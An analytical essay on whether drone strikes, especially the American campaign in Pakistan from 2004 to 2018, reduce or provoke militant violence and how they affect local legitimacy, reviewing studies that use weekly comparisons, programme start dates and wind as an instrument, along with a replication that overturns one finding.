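# Legitimacy costs of coercion carried out by automated systems

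## Remote strikes, legitimacy and how backlash is measured

A remote strike is an attack by an aircraft, drone or missile whose operators are far from the target and at little risk. In late 2002 an American drone killed a senior al-Qaeda leader and five other men in Yemen, and the United States has since used drones against armed groups in Pakistan, Somalia, Libya, Iraq and Syria, among other places. Other states now carry out drone strikes too, and software helps some of them choose targets. People who live where the missiles land may respond by joining the insurgents, protesting or refusing to talk to the police. Backlash, which much of the literature calls blowback, is the added violence, recruitment, protest or refusal to cooperate that a use of force causes.

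Analysts have disagreed for years about whether American drone strikes in Pakistan reduce militant violence, and whether they turn local people against the government that allowed them. After a strike kills a militant commander, for example, one analyst might conclude that his district is safer because bombings there fell over the next month, while another finds that bombings rose across the country. *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, by the economists Saeed and Spagat, sorts the published studies into those that find strikes suppress militant violence and those that find that they increase it, with several careful papers on each side.

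### Coercion and degrees of automation

Coercion is the use or threat of force to change what other people choose to do. Killing a commander removes one man from the fight, but as coercion it also works on everyone who hears about it. Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, describes the American drone campaigns as coercion that punishes armed groups, presses them to stop, and deters others from joining or sheltering them. That deterrence depends on the judgement of people who are not militants.

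A signature strike targets people whose behaviour fits a pattern thought to indicate militants. The attackers do not know the identities of the people they are killing, unlike in a strike on a named man from a list.

Automation is separate from distance and comes in degrees. In an ordinary drone strike, a human picks the target and decides to fire, from a control room that may be on another continent. In an AI-mediated decision, a human formally decides on the basis of targets, scores or alerts produced by software, but an officer who approves a list after a few seconds may add very little to it. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. An infantry patrol can work from a software-generated list and a drone crew can work without one, so findings about drones do not necessarily apply to AI. Signature strikes can involve any of these degrees of automation,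 since an analyst can look for the pattern by eye or a program can search for it in phone records.

### Legitimacy as a claim and as a belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes normative and descriptive senses of legitimacy. In the normative sense, a legitimate authority has a right to rule, whatever its subjects think. In the descriptive sense, which the sociologist Max Weber used, legitimacy refers to what people believe about the authority. *Critical Responsiveness*, an essay in political philosophy, separates the question of why people put up with the power of others from the question of whether they should. Research on backlash bears on the first question. Residents' anger or approval after a strike may not match lawyers' judgments of it.

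Local legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to an authority, that it has a right to use force and deserves cooperation. This belief differs from obedience, and Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, likewise separate a felt obligation to obey from actual compliance with laws and regulations. Their model, applied to African survey data, traces the sense of obligation to the trustworthiness of government and the fairness of its procedures. They studied how citizens see their own governments, so the model extends to a foreign air force only by analogy. The analogy still seems useful, because a covert strike gives residents no charge to answer and no office to complain to. A village may also comply out of fear alone, in which case an observer who judges legitimacy by compliance will overestimate it.

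The attacking country's public also judges strikes, but its opinions are a different kind of evidence from opinions in the country being struck. Walsh cites experimental work in which Americans supported drone strikes more readily than otherwise identical attacks that put American personnel at risk. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* reports a March 2021 survey experiment that likewise measures how members of the public judge strikes, not how people judge strikes on their own district. Surveys in Pakistan usually find large majorities against the strikes, but Saeed and Spagat point out that a well-known 2014 poll by the Pew Research Center did not cover the tribal areas, where nearly all the missiles fell.

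### Why selective violence is supposed to work

Much of the research on drones borrows a theory from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas. In a civil war, insurgents hide among civilians, who often know who they are, so each side wants information from civilians and wants to stop them from helping the other side. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) classifies the violence used for these ends by whether the attacker determines guilt individually or collectively. Selective violence targets individuals for what they have done, while indiscriminate violence targets people by association, usually because of where they live.

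Selective violence secures cooperation because it leaves people a way to be safe. If an army kills only those who help the rebels, a farmer who does not help them can expect to live. Under indiscriminate violence, he may die whether or not he complies, so compliance does not protect him, while the rebels can offer a warning, a hiding place or a gun. Kalyvas quotes a German report from the occupied Soviet Union, which said an average citizen reasoned that staying with the Germans meant certain death sooner or later, while joining the partisans offered some chance of survival. In occupied Poland, members of the resistance often had better identity papers than people who had stayed out of it, and an organisation to hide them when the police came.

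People who know they are innocent are also easier to catch, because they do not run. Kalyvas cites a Greek villager who recalled that a German raid caught exactly the men with no ties to the partisans, because the others usually slept outside the village. Anger adds to these effects, but Kalyvas argues that outraged civilians take up arms only where an organisation exists to make use of their anger, and mostly submit where there is none.

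Kalyvas calls the claim that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive "a conjecture". At the time, nobody had run controlled comparisons of wars with and without it, and a few detailed studies had found that it sometimes worked. Later results have not settled the matter. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* describes findings on both sides, but no theory that explains when the coercive effect outweighs the harm to the perpetrator. The argument is also limited because it assumes that at least one side is trying to control the population and that civilians have a rival to turn to.

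Three points in the theory matter particularly for strikes from the air.

Violence works as a selective deterrent when people believe it is selective and fails when they don't, whatever is in the attacker's records. Walsh reports an estimate, based on press accounts up to 2011, that drones in Pakistan killed 19 to 26 militants for each confirmed civilian, a better ratio than for the other kinds of military force used for comparison. Yet Pakistanis commonly object that the drones kill large numbers of civilians. That objection can be true even if the estimate is correct, and it matters more for deterrence.

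People also have to know what the punishable act is. Kalyvas draws on criminologists who hold that a threat must be publicly known and personal to be persuasive. Signature strikes do badly by that standard even when they are accurate, because the pattern of behavior that triggers a strike is secret, and people who want to avoid being targeted cannot tell which habits to give up.

To strike selectively, an army must know who did what. In Kalyvas's account, it learns this mainly from neighbours who denounce one another, and they will do so only if someone can protect them from revenge. That protection requires holding the ground, which a drone cannot do. Kalyvas thought photographs and captured documents a poor substitute, hard to interpret and of limited value in contested zones. In *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, a review of later research, Kalyvas (2012) accepts that powerful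 forces can sometimes do without willing neighbours. Paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja relied on guerrilla defectors, and Israel managed to strike selectively in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. Long surveillance by drone may be another way to get this information, as its advocates claim.

### What studies count as backlash

Researchers measure at least four outcomes: attacks, recruitment, opinions, and cooperation with the state. A campaign can improve one and worsen another.

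Attacks are the easiest sign of backlash to count, because newspapers report bombings. But the number of attacks depends on what militants can do as well as what they want to do. A strike that kills a bomb-maker may lead to a month with few attacks in a district where resentment is growing. Attacks can also rise without any new recruits. Walsh argues that groups in Pakistan answered strikes with bombings to show supporters that they could still fight, and to push the government to stop helping the Americans. The results also depend on the area studied. Saeed and Spagat observe that the studies that find a calming effect looked only near the strikes, while militants come from many parts of Pakistan and can respond far away.

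Recruitment is hard to observe because armed groups do not publish their membership. It also has little to do with average opinion. A few hundred recruits would barely show up in a survey, but that is a large number for an insurgency. Saeed and Spagat note that large numbers of Pakistanis could support the strikes while a small minority hated them enough to take up arms.

Opinion surveys are difficult to conduct in a war zone, where respondents may be afraid of who is listening. Approval also does not guarantee cooperation. A shopkeeper may be glad that a commander is dead but still refuse to name his successor, because the shop is near the commander's friends and far from the state's soldiers. Polls would then show an improvement even though the police receive no more tips than before. Conversely, someone who detests the strikes may keep paying taxes and reporting strangers for reasons unrelated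 to drones.

### The American campaign in Pakistan, 2004–2018

More of the evidence comes from Pakistan than from any other country. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran nearly all the strikes there, and almost all of them hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, seven districts on the Afghan border that Pakistan merged into a neighbouring province in 2018. The campaign began on 17 June 2004, when a Hellfire missile killed the Taliban commander Nek Muhammad in South Waziristan. There were nine strikes from 2005 to 2007, 36 in 2008, a peak of 122 in 2010 and 10 in 2015. According to New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025), as of June 2025 nobody had documented an American strike there since mid-2018.

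The public counts come mainly from the Washington think tank New America, the Long War Journal and the London-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Saeed and Spagat break down New America's figures by president.

| | Bush | Obama | Trump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 48 | 353 | 13 | 414 |
| All deaths | 399–540 | 1,934–3,094 | 33–68 | 2,366–3,702 |
| Militants | 218–326 | 1,659–2,683 | 33–62 | 1,910–3,071 |
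| Civilians | 116–137 | 129–162 | 0–4 | 245–303 |
| Status unknown | 65–77 | 146–249 | 0–2 | 211–328 |

The Bureau's totals, which appear in Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan*, are 430 strikes and 2,515 to 4,026 deaths, both fairly close to New America's. The two trackers differ much more on civilian deaths. The Bureau counts 424 to 969, including 172 to 207 children, so its upper figure is more than three times New America's. The introduction to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Drone wars* (2017) says the data come from officials, credible media, academic sources and occasionally the Bureau's own researchers, and warns that the figures change as understanding of particular strikes changes. Sources also have their own motives. The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People* notes that al-Qaeda and the Taliban have exploited presumably exaggerated civilian tolls and denied the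 deaths of their own commanders.

The pattern of killing changed along with the pace. By New America's count, strikes under Bush killed an average of about 0.35 militant leaders and at least 2.4 civilians each. Under Obama, the averages were 0.18 leaders and roughly 0.4 civilians. Saeed and Spagat, following the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, attribute much of this change to signature strikes, in which operators watched people for some time before firing and hit many more low-ranking men. That explanation depends on victims being labeled correctly, but press reports may well list unidentified victims as militants if the attacker took them for militants.

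Pakistan's government secretly helped the American drone campaign while publicly denying any part in it and protesting against it. The drones flew from Shamsi, an air base in the province of Baluchistan, and Pakistani officials received regular briefings on the strikes. Pervez Musharraf, who was president until 2008, later admitted consenting to some of them. According to an American diplomatic cable of August 2008, Prime Minister Yusuf Raza Gilani told the ambassador that he did not mind the strikes if they hit the right people, and added, "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it." The United States did not officially acknowledge the programme until 2012. Residents could blame either government or both, and neither gave them a candid account, which makes it harder to measure how the strikes affected each government's standing.

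### Why a raw correlation proves little

Strikes and suicide bombings in Pakistan rose and fell together. Saeed and Spagat also compare the number of suicide bombings in the month after each strike with the average for the whole period. They find about one more bombing than average, or 0.68 more if they count only the days on which the difference is statistically significant. They decline to draw a causal conclusion from this comparison.

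Confounding, in which a third factor influences both of the things being compared, makes it hard to measure how strikes affect militant violence. Strikes go where militants are active. Imagine a group that carried out eight bombings in the autumn and doubled in size over the winter. Without strikes, it would carry out fifteen in the spring. Its larger camps and heavier phone traffic attract drone strikes, which reduce that number to twelve. An analyst who compares the two seasons sees four more bombings after the strikes and blames the strikes, which in fact prevented three. The error can also run the other way. If the CIA strikes hardest when violence is at its worst, and the violence then subsides because two factions have made peace, an analyst making the same comparison will wrongly credit the strikes with the decline.

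In Pakistan, attacks could also lead directly to strikes, because Pakistani intelligence agencies gave the CIA the names of militants they knew had carried out violence inside the country. Adding more data of the same kind does not separate this effect from any effect of strikes on attacks. Researchers have instead looked for an instrumental variable, something that changes the number of strikes but does not otherwise affect the militants' plans, such as cloud cover over Waziristan.

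## How drone campaigns can reduce insurgent attacks

Drone strikes could reduce insurgent violence in several ways, only some of which depend on whom they kill. A group that loses its bomb-maker will probably plant fewer bombs. A group may also plant fewer bombs if its bomb-maker is alive but now afraid to use a telephone, travel by day or meet strangers. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, call the first process degradation and the second disruption.

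### Killing, hiding and suspicion

Degradation is the loss of people whose skills, money or contacts a group cannot easily replace. Groups can usually find successors, and the Long War Journal (2013) observed that al-Qaeda had replaced the leaders it lost to drones. Johnston and Sarbahi accept that groups promote new men but expect them to be worse at the job, especially in Waziristan, where bringing in an experienced militant from abroad was costly and difficult. They cite 2012 studies by Patrick Johnston and Bryan Price, who compared many armed groups and found that those that lost their top leader became weaker. Jenna Jordan argues instead that groups rarely collapse after losing a leader, and that killing leaders may backfire against large, old, religious organisations like al-Qaeda. Johnston and Sarbahi reply that Jordan examined only groups that had lost a leader, which leaves no baseline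 for how often groups collapse without such a loss.

Killing a group's leader can also start a fight over who succeeds him. After a drone killed Baitullah Mehsud, the head of the Pakistani Taliban, in August 2009, two of his commanders became bitter rivals for the post. Such a feud may distract a group from its enemies, but it may also lead each faction to kill more civilians to show its strength.

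Drone campaigns disrupt the militants who survive the strikes. According to Walsh, they move house often and switch from efficient means of communication to slower ones that are harder to intercept. In letters captured by American forces, Osama bin Laden advised followers not to leave their safe houses on clear days. In August 2010, he recommended that they move to Kunar, an Afghan province where mountains and trees would hide them from aircraft. Each precaution makes it harder for them to operate. A courier may need days to deliver a message that would take a minute by phone, and fighters who stay indoors whenever the sky is clear have little time to train.

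Strikes also make militants distrust the people around them. When a missile hits the right car, the target's associates are likely to conclude that somebody told the CIA who was in it. They may then suspect their drivers, guards and hosts, and turn away recruits they cannot vouch for. This can weaken a group while making it more dangerous to its neighbours, because militants kill people they suspect of informing. Tribal elders are frequent victims because they deal with the government for their tribes.

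Kalyvas argues that an army must control an area to strike selectively there. Johnston and Sarbahi argue that drones change this, because they let the United States watch and threaten individuals in districts where it has no troops. If so, militants would no longer be safe in such districts, even when they control them.

### Weeks with strikes and weeks without

To test these ideas, Johnston and Sarbahi used data from January 2007 to September 2011. Each of their 1,729 observations covered one of the seven tribal districts, known as agencies, for one week. The list of strikes came from New America, and the data on attacks came from an American government database. The researchers counted attacks on civilians but not those on military targets. A separate Indian database recorded attacks on tribal elders.

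Attacks were already rising when the strikes became frequent, so the raw totals would make drones look harmful. Johnston and Sarbahi therefore estimated an equation that in its simplest form reads:

attacks = agency effect + week effect + *b* × strikes + error

The agency effect accounts for whatever stays constant in a district, such as its terrain, and the week effect accounts for whatever all the districts share in a given week, such as heavy snow or a religious festival. With both accounted for, *b* is the change in attacks associated with one more strike in that district and week. It estimates the per-strike effect, which is the change in violence caused by one more strike while a campaign is under way.

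*b* measures a causal effect only if the exact week of a strike is close to random. Johnston and Sarbahi give several reasons to think it is. Clouds hide targets, commanders send drones to other wars, some drones carry no missiles, so another aircraft has to be called in, and the officials who must approve a strike keep their own schedules. A strike can easily slip to the following week for any of these reasons. Alfano, Clarr and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Drones*, later found that American strikes in Pakistan and three other countries are more likely before US elections, which have little to do with militants' plans, and that unusually cloudy skies at those times lead to postponed or redirected strikes.

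Other influences are more troublesome. For example, militants are easier to hit when they gather for a council, and they are not carrying out attacks while they meet, so the same meeting could lead to both a strike and fewer attacks that week. Johnston and Sarbahi urge caution about causation because this kind of selection bias is possible.

The average agency suffered 0.88 attacks a week. In a week with a drone strike, the estimate falls by a little under a quarter, to 0.68, and the estimated number of people killed or wounded falls from 2.77 to 1.73. Johnston and Sarbahi warn that the casualty estimate probably overstates what drones could achieve, because it assumes an additional strike in every agency every week. Even in 2010, the busiest year, there was on average about one strike per agency every three weeks.

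Attacks on tribal elders also fell, but the evidence for this is thin. The dataset contains only about 22 such attacks, and the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. In the preferred model, it is not significant even at that level once Johnston and Sarbahi account for the deaths of militant leaders. The evidence on leaders is somewhat better. Strikes that killed a leader were associated with a drop in attacks about two and a half times as large as that after other strikes, although the dataset has only about 40 such deaths and shows no clear additional effect on casualties.

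Johnston and Sarbahi's result for the seven tribal agencies also comes largely from one of them, North Waziristan. By the Long War Journal's count, 314 of the 331 strikes up to January 2013 hit North and South Waziristan. When Johnston and Sarbahi analysed those two agencies separately, they found a clear reduction in attacks in the North and no significant change in the South, although dozens of strikes hit the South in those years.

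The result is also limited to the week of the strike, as Johnston and Sarbahi concede. They looked for effects up to five weeks after a strike, but the estimates for attacks in the later weeks are small, some above zero and some below. There is no clear sign that militants later make up for the attacks they skipped, and no sign of lasting calm. Johnston and Sarbahi also had no data on recruitment. If a strike prevents a bombing but angers a teenager who becomes a bomber two years later, their method captures only the prevented bombing.

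### The effect of the whole programme

Comparing weeks with drone strikes to weeks without them misses any effect that is present in both. If militants stay off the phone all year because a drone might be overhead, the two kinds of week look alike, and an analyst would conclude that drones do little. This change in behaviour, caused by the expectation of being watched or struck, is called the anticipatory effect. To capture it, researchers have to estimate the programme effect, which is the change in violence caused by having a whole campaign, including surveillance, compared with having none.

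*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore 2019) tries to measure how the American drone programme affected insurgent violence in Pakistan. It is hard to say when the programme began, because strikes were rare before 2008, so Mir and Moore rely on details of cooperation between the American and Pakistani governments. According to Saeed and Spagat, Mir and Moore's interviews suggest that President Musharraf secretly approved more frequent strikes under the pressure that followed the assassination of Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, in December 2007. Officials from both countries told Mir and Moore that he offered the CIA a "flight box", an area of permitted airspace, over North Waziristan. Such an agreement gives the programme a starting date and a boundary, so analysts can compare how violence changed after that date inside and outside the boundary.

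In the year before the programme, the affected area had around 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. Mir and Moore estimate that the programme reduced attacks by nine to thirteen a month and casualties by 51 to 86. Even the lower estimates are more than two-fifths of the attacks and half of the casualties.

Mir and Moore then argue that the damage from the strikes cannot fully account for a drop of this size. A rough calculation with the weekly results supports this. In 2010, the CIA carried out about ten strikes a month. If each prevented a fifth of an attack, as the weekly comparison implies, the strikes would have prevented two attacks a month, far fewer than nine. The two studies count different kinds of attack, so the calculation is only indicative, but the gap is wide. According to Saeed and Spagat, Mir and Moore attribute 75 per cent of the programme's effect to anticipation.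 Insurgents who thought they were at risk took precautions that severely limited their movement and communication and eroded trust within their groups.

The share of the drop attributed to anticipation of strikes is uncertain because it comes partly from subtraction. The drop that remains after an analyst accounts for the strikes' damage could be due to anticipation, but it could also be due to a truce, an army offensive or an error in estimating what would have happened without drones. Much of the argument therefore relies on interviews. Mir's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* draws on fieldwork to report that the constant expectation of strikes crippled the groups' routine movement and communication, and that leaders and ordinary fighters regularly suspected one another of spying for the drone programme. This matches the behaviour in bin Laden's letters. The evidence makes anticipation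 a believable explanation, but interviews cannot show whether it accounts for three-quarters of the drop or one-third.

If drones reduce attacks mainly because militants expect strikes, the effect should depend on keeping the drones overhead. Militants who stop expecting strikes can start using their phones again. The method is also indiscriminate in one respect, because civilians under the same drones may feel the same fear even when every missile hits its intended target.

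### Intelligence, speed and a helpful government

The results in Waziristan may not hold in other countries where the United States has flown armed drones. *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (Mir 2018) attributes the variation in how well campaigns work to what Mir calls the Legibility and Speed-of-Exploitation System. Legibility is how well the attacker knows the civilian population in which militants hide, and speed of exploitation is how fast it can act on a lead.

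In Mir's account, knowledge of the population comes from detailed records that the local government shares, large-scale interception of communications, and long drone observation of how people in a district normally live. Speed matters because militants keep moving, so most intelligence is soon out of date. Acting on it in time requires enough analysts to process it, commanders with the authority to order strikes without asking superiors to approve each one, and armed aircraft nearby.

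From 2008, the United States had all of this in Waziristan. It sent a large fleet of drones, flew them from nearby bases, and received extensive covert help from Pakistani intelligence against al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. Mir finds that both groups then lost bases, suffered growing desertions and split politically, and that these effects appear to have lasted until 2014. In Yemen, by contrast, American forces did not keep up aerial surveillance of the targeted regions before 2013, the Yemeni state could offer little support, and the targeting rules were strict. Yemen differed from Pakistan in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates Mir's theory but is a weak test of it.

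The Pakistani government also had its own aims in helping the drone campaign. According to the International Crisis Group's *Drones Myths and Reality in Pakistan* (2013), the Pakistani military wanted more control over the choice of targets, often to punish its enemies and sometimes, allegedly, to protect militants it had good relations with. It allegedly protected the leaders of the Haqqani network, an Afghan insurgent group based in North Waziristan, among others. A cooperating state may therefore make strikes more accurate against some groups and less likely against others.

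Mir found no tangible increase in local recruitment as a result of civilian deaths. Surviving mid-level members of both groups described desertions and a shortage of men, and said they struggled to use new recruits because they feared the recruits were spies. These members knew the conditions in their own units well but would know less about, for example, a student in Lahore who joined a different organisation. Members who stayed through the campaign may also remember it differently from those who joined because of it.

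Mir calls it troubling that the strikes weakened the groups despite harming civilians. An army that depends on local informers has a practical reason to treat civilians well, but an attacker with intercepted calls, government records and months of video needs their goodwill much less. None of Mir's conditions requires residents to consider the strikes legitimate.

### What else changed, and where the militants went

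The Pakistani army was also fighting in the tribal areas. It began a major operation in Bajaur, at the northern end of the region, in 2008, and another in South Waziristan in October 2009. The weekly equation accounts for constant features of each agency and for changes shared by all seven, but not for three months of fighting in one of them. Ground troops might reduce attacks by overrunning camps, or they might provoke more attacks. The operations also complicate any comparison with areas outside the flight box. If an offensive in Bajaur set off a wave of bombings there, Waziristan would look calmer even if drones had no effect.

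Mir writes that the army's operations complemented the drones by consolidating the gains from the strikes. This is plausible, but it also means that the army was partly responsible for the militants' decline up to 2014.

The news agency IPS News reported in 2011 that two-thirds of the drone strikes in 2008 hit targets associated with Jalaluddin Haqqani and Mullah Nazeer, commanders who supported the war in Afghanistan but opposed attacks on the Pakistani government. Killing their men would do little directly to reduce attacks on the Pakistani state. If drones nevertheless caused such attacks to fall that year, they probably did so mainly by frightening other groups. That would fit Mir and Moore's account, but we would equally expect the same pattern if something other than drones had caused the fall.

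Militants could also have left the struck areas. Dozens of al-Qaeda and Afghan Taliban members were in custody in Baluchistan after the campaign escalated, which suggests that some had moved there. To check whether violence had moved with the militants, Johnston and Sarbahi examined progressively larger areas around the struck agencies, from within 25 kilometres to within 150, including parts of eastern Afghanistan. Attacks fell within 25 kilometres and casualties within 50. They found no reliable increase in violence farther out, which is fairly good evidence that militants did not simply continue their attacks nearby.

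It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the country, because Islamabad, Lahore and Karachi are all more than 150 kilometres from Waziristan. Walsh reports that attacks in Pakistan's cities followed the strikes, and Saeed and Spagat find an increase in suicide bombings nationwide. Both results could be correct even if attacks in Waziristan fell. If a programme prevented ten attacks a month there and led to three more in the cities, Pakistan would have fewer attacks in total but might have more deaths, since a bomb in a crowded market can kill more people than several rural ambushes.

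## How strikes can provoke more attacks

In March 2009, militants attacked a police academy in Lahore and killed eighteen people. Baitullah Mehsud, who then led the Pakistani Taliban, said the attack was "in retaliation for the continued drone strikes by the United States". *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?* (Jaeger and Siddique, 2011) quotes his statement to illustrate a possible reprisal. But the Taliban had been attacking targets across Pakistan since 2007 and might have hit the academy anyway. Militant leaders also gain by presenting attacks as a defence of their people, so claims like Mehsud's are weak evidence of what caused an attack.

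### Revenge, lost control and displacement

A group that wants revenge for a drone strike cannot reach the distant operators, so its available targets include Pakistani police and soldiers, whom it regards as American collaborators. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Saeed and Spagat argue that militants prepared suicide attacks in advance and carried them out as visible replies to strikes. This would explain how a group under pressure could respond within weeks, even though bombings take time to plan.

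Attacks can also increase because nobody is restraining the fighters. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) treats an armed group as an organisation whose leaders and fighters want different things. Leaders often want less violence, especially against civilians, because they have seen the group lose support over it. To restrain fighters, they must give orders and punish those who disobey. Doing either can reveal a leader's location, and a new leader whose predecessor has just died in a drone strike may prefer to stay hidden. The silence and isolation that Mir counts as damage to the groups could therefore also leave their most violent members unrestrained.

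The third route is displacement. In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and Walsh (2022) argue that strikes push militants from the countryside into cities, where they do not know the ground and the government is stronger, so they turn to bombing civilians.

Each route should produce a different pattern of attacks. Revenge attacks should come fairly soon after a strike, target the state, and carry a claim of responsibility, since militants gain little from retaliation that nobody recognises. If leaders lose control of their fighters, there should be more attacks that the leaders would rather not claim. Displacement should produce more attacks on urban civilians and perhaps fewer in the places that the militants left. All three can happen without ordinary Pakistanis changing their view of anyone. Any new recruits that strikes bring in would be a further effect.

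### Wind as an instrument

*Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023) uses wind as an instrumental variable to test whether strikes cause attacks. It covers 420 American strikes in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016 and counts militant attacks nationwide.

Suppose a commander tossed a coin every morning and cancelled the day's strikes if it landed tails. Heads days and tails days would not otherwise differ systematically, so any difference in later attacks would have to come from the strikes. Wind might serve the same purpose as the coin, because drones are light. According to an American tactical guide, a typical one cannot fly in crosswinds above 15 knots, or about 28 kilometres an hour. Gusts at Miran Shah, the main town of North Waziristan, exceeded that speed on 989 of the 4,018 days in the data.

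The calculation has two stages. The first predicts strikes from the wind:

strikes today = *a*₀ + *a*₁ × wind gusts today + controls + error

The second uses those predictions in place of the actual number of strikes:

average attacks per day over the next seven days = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × predicted strikes today + controls + error

The controls include recent attacks, Pakistani army operations, the day of the week, the calendar month, Ramadan and a steady trend over time. With these controls, predicted strikes vary only with the wind, so *b*₁ should be free of the confounding that affects a direct comparison.

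*Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, a 2019 working paper by Mahmood and Jetter, uses wind gusts as an instrument for drone strikes. When gusts are ten kilometres an hour stronger, there are 0.021 fewer strikes that day, about a fifth of the daily average of 0.10. The estimate of *b*₁, the effect of one strike on the number of attacks a day over the next week, is 4.377. This implies that the same gusts are followed by 0.092 fewer attacks a day over that week. With a single instrument, the method amounts to dividing the change in attacks by the change in strikes, which attributes the whole change in attacks to the change in strikes.

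This use of wind is valid only if wind affects later attacks through drone strikes alone. It would not be valid if, for example, the Americans passed intelligence to the Pakistani army on days when drones could not fly, and the army then raided the militants. Mahmood and Jetter found no significant relationship between wind and either Pakistani military operations or attacks on the same day.

The anticipatory effect could also bias the estimate, because militants who believe that drones stay away in bad weather may use windy days to travel and plan. Wind would then lead to more attacks later, even though it prevented strikes. This would make strikes look less provocative than they are, so it cannot explain the increase in attacks that Mahmood and Jetter found.

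An ordinary regression on the same data shows almost no relationship between strikes and later attacks. Using wind as the instrument, Mahmood and Jetter estimate that each strike raises attacks by 2.93 a day over the following week. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023) reproduced this figure exactly in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*. Mahmood and Jetter attribute the difference between the two results to confounding, for instance from secret arrests that lead the CIA to other militants and also disrupt their attacks.

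The wind-based estimate applies only to strikes whose timing depends on the weather. The CIA might strike an especially valuable target regardless of the wind, and the results provide little evidence about the consequences of such a strike.

### How large the estimate is

Mahmood and Jetter conclude that drone strikes caused up to 19 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016, resulting in more than 3,000 deaths. How such percentages are calculated matters, because the estimate itself implies a much larger figure.

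The estimate is in attacks per day, averaged over seven days. Taken literally, 2.93 more attacks a day means about 20 more attacks in the week after each strike. Over 420 strikes, that is about 8,600 attacks, or three-quarters of the 11,461 in the data. The 2019 estimate of 4.377 implies nearly 12,900, which is more attacks than took place.

In the 2019 version, Mahmood and Jetter instead multiply 4.377 by the average of 0.10 strikes a day and divide the result by the average of 2.85 attacks a day, which gives 16 per cent. They then apply that share to all 18,524 deaths from terrorism in the period to get 2,964 deaths, which assumes that the additional attacks were as deadly as the rest. The same calculation with the published estimate of 2.93 gives 10.7 per cent. *Killing to Multiply?*, their summary for the Mahbub ul Haq Research Centre (MHRC) in Lahore, gives a range of 10.7 to 12.5 per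 cent, so 19 per cent is well above their main estimates.

This arithmetic treats a strike as causing about three attacks in total, although the equation describes about three a day for a week. The two would be consistent if the estimate describes longer periods, in which one more strike a day went with about three more attacks a day. The results for other time windows suggest something like this. In the 2019 version, the daily increase stays about the same from the fifteenth day after a strike to the sixtieth. If each strike had that effect, it would cause about 200 attacks in those weeks alone. The method more likely picked up slow changes in violence that happened to coincide with slow changes in wind and strikes.

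### Newspapers, protests and searches

Mahmood and Jetter also examined whether strikes affected people outside the armed groups. They used a program that counts emotional words to measure the tone of articles in *The News International*, Pakistan's largest English-language newspaper. After strikes, articles about drones contained more words expressing anger and other negative emotions, but also more words expressing positive emotions, which they call a polarised response. Some articles may have welcomed a commander's death while others condemned the violation of Pakistani territory, but a word count cannot distinguish these reactions.

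The findings on attitudes to the United States changed between versions. In 2019, Mahmood and Jetter reported that articles about the United States used angrier language even when they did not mention drones, which would suggest that strikes damaged America's reputation more generally. According to the MHRC summary, anger towards the United States rose only in articles that also discussed drones. This narrower effect is much less surprising, because an article about a deadly strike is likely to contain angry words whatever its author thinks of America.

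Protests are closer to backlash in the sense of action against those responsible. A database of news reports contains 3,745 protests in Pakistan against the United States over the eleven years, slightly less than one a day. In the 2019 estimates, each strike leads to two to four more protests a day over the following days and weeks. Google searches for "jihad", "Taliban video" and the name of an extremist magazine also rose, while searches related to American aid and immigration did not change. A frightened parent might look up a Taliban video after a bombing, and Mahmood and Jetter concede that searching for a radical term does not make someone a terrorist.

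Even if these effects are real, they mainly concern Pakistanis who live far from the strikes. Few people in Waziristan would have read an English newspaper or had the internet access to show up in the search data, so the results are poor evidence of legitimacy in the tribal areas.

### What happened when other economists added year effects

Haddad and colleagues reproduced every result in the published article and then tested the main one, an increase in attacks, in four ways. The increase remained when they dropped all the control variables, used different statistical software, or let an automated procedure choose the controls. It disappeared when they added year fixed effects, which account for any differences between years.

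The table compares the published result with the same calculation after this change.

| | Published result | With year fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily strikes per unit of wind gust | −0.0028 | +0.0006 |
| First-stage F-statistic | 19.4 | 1.06 |
| Change in daily attacks per strike | +2.93 | −3.74 |
| Standard error of that change | 1.02 | 5.11 |
| *p*-value | 0.004 | 0.46 |

The first-stage F-statistic measures how well wind predicts strikes after accounting for the controls. Researchers usually want a value of at least 10. An instrument unrelated to strikes, such as a column of random numbers, would typically produce a value near 1. The method divides the change in attacks by the change in strikes, so the estimate becomes very unstable when the change in strikes is close to zero. The estimate of −3.74 therefore does not show that strikes reduce attacks. Its standard error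 is so large that the estimate is also compatible with the published increase of 2.93.

The year effects confine the comparison to days within the same year. If crosswinds cause flights to be cancelled, windier days should have fewer strikes than calmer days in the same year. Haddad and colleagues found no clear link within years, and in 2013 and 2014 windier days had more strikes. The negative relationship between wind and strikes came from comparing years, since the calmer years had more strikes.

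Those differences between years are a poor substitute for random assignment. There are only eleven years, and the number of strikes rose and fell mainly because American policy changed. If the years with the most strikes happened to be less windy, wind will predict strikes across the whole period even if no pilot ever cancelled a flight because of it. Militant attacks also rose and then fell over the period, for many reasons besides drones. Mahmood and Jetter control for a linear trend, which cannot account for a rise followed by a fall.

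Mahmood and Jetter could reply that militants do not control the weather from year to year either, so controlling for year effects discards useful information. This defence would be stronger with many more years of data. Mahmood's *Current Projects* page, which includes work published in 2026, lists the article but no reply to the replication. Its summary of the article attributes 17.5 per cent of attacks and up to 6,000 deaths to drone strikes, which differs from the totals given earlier.

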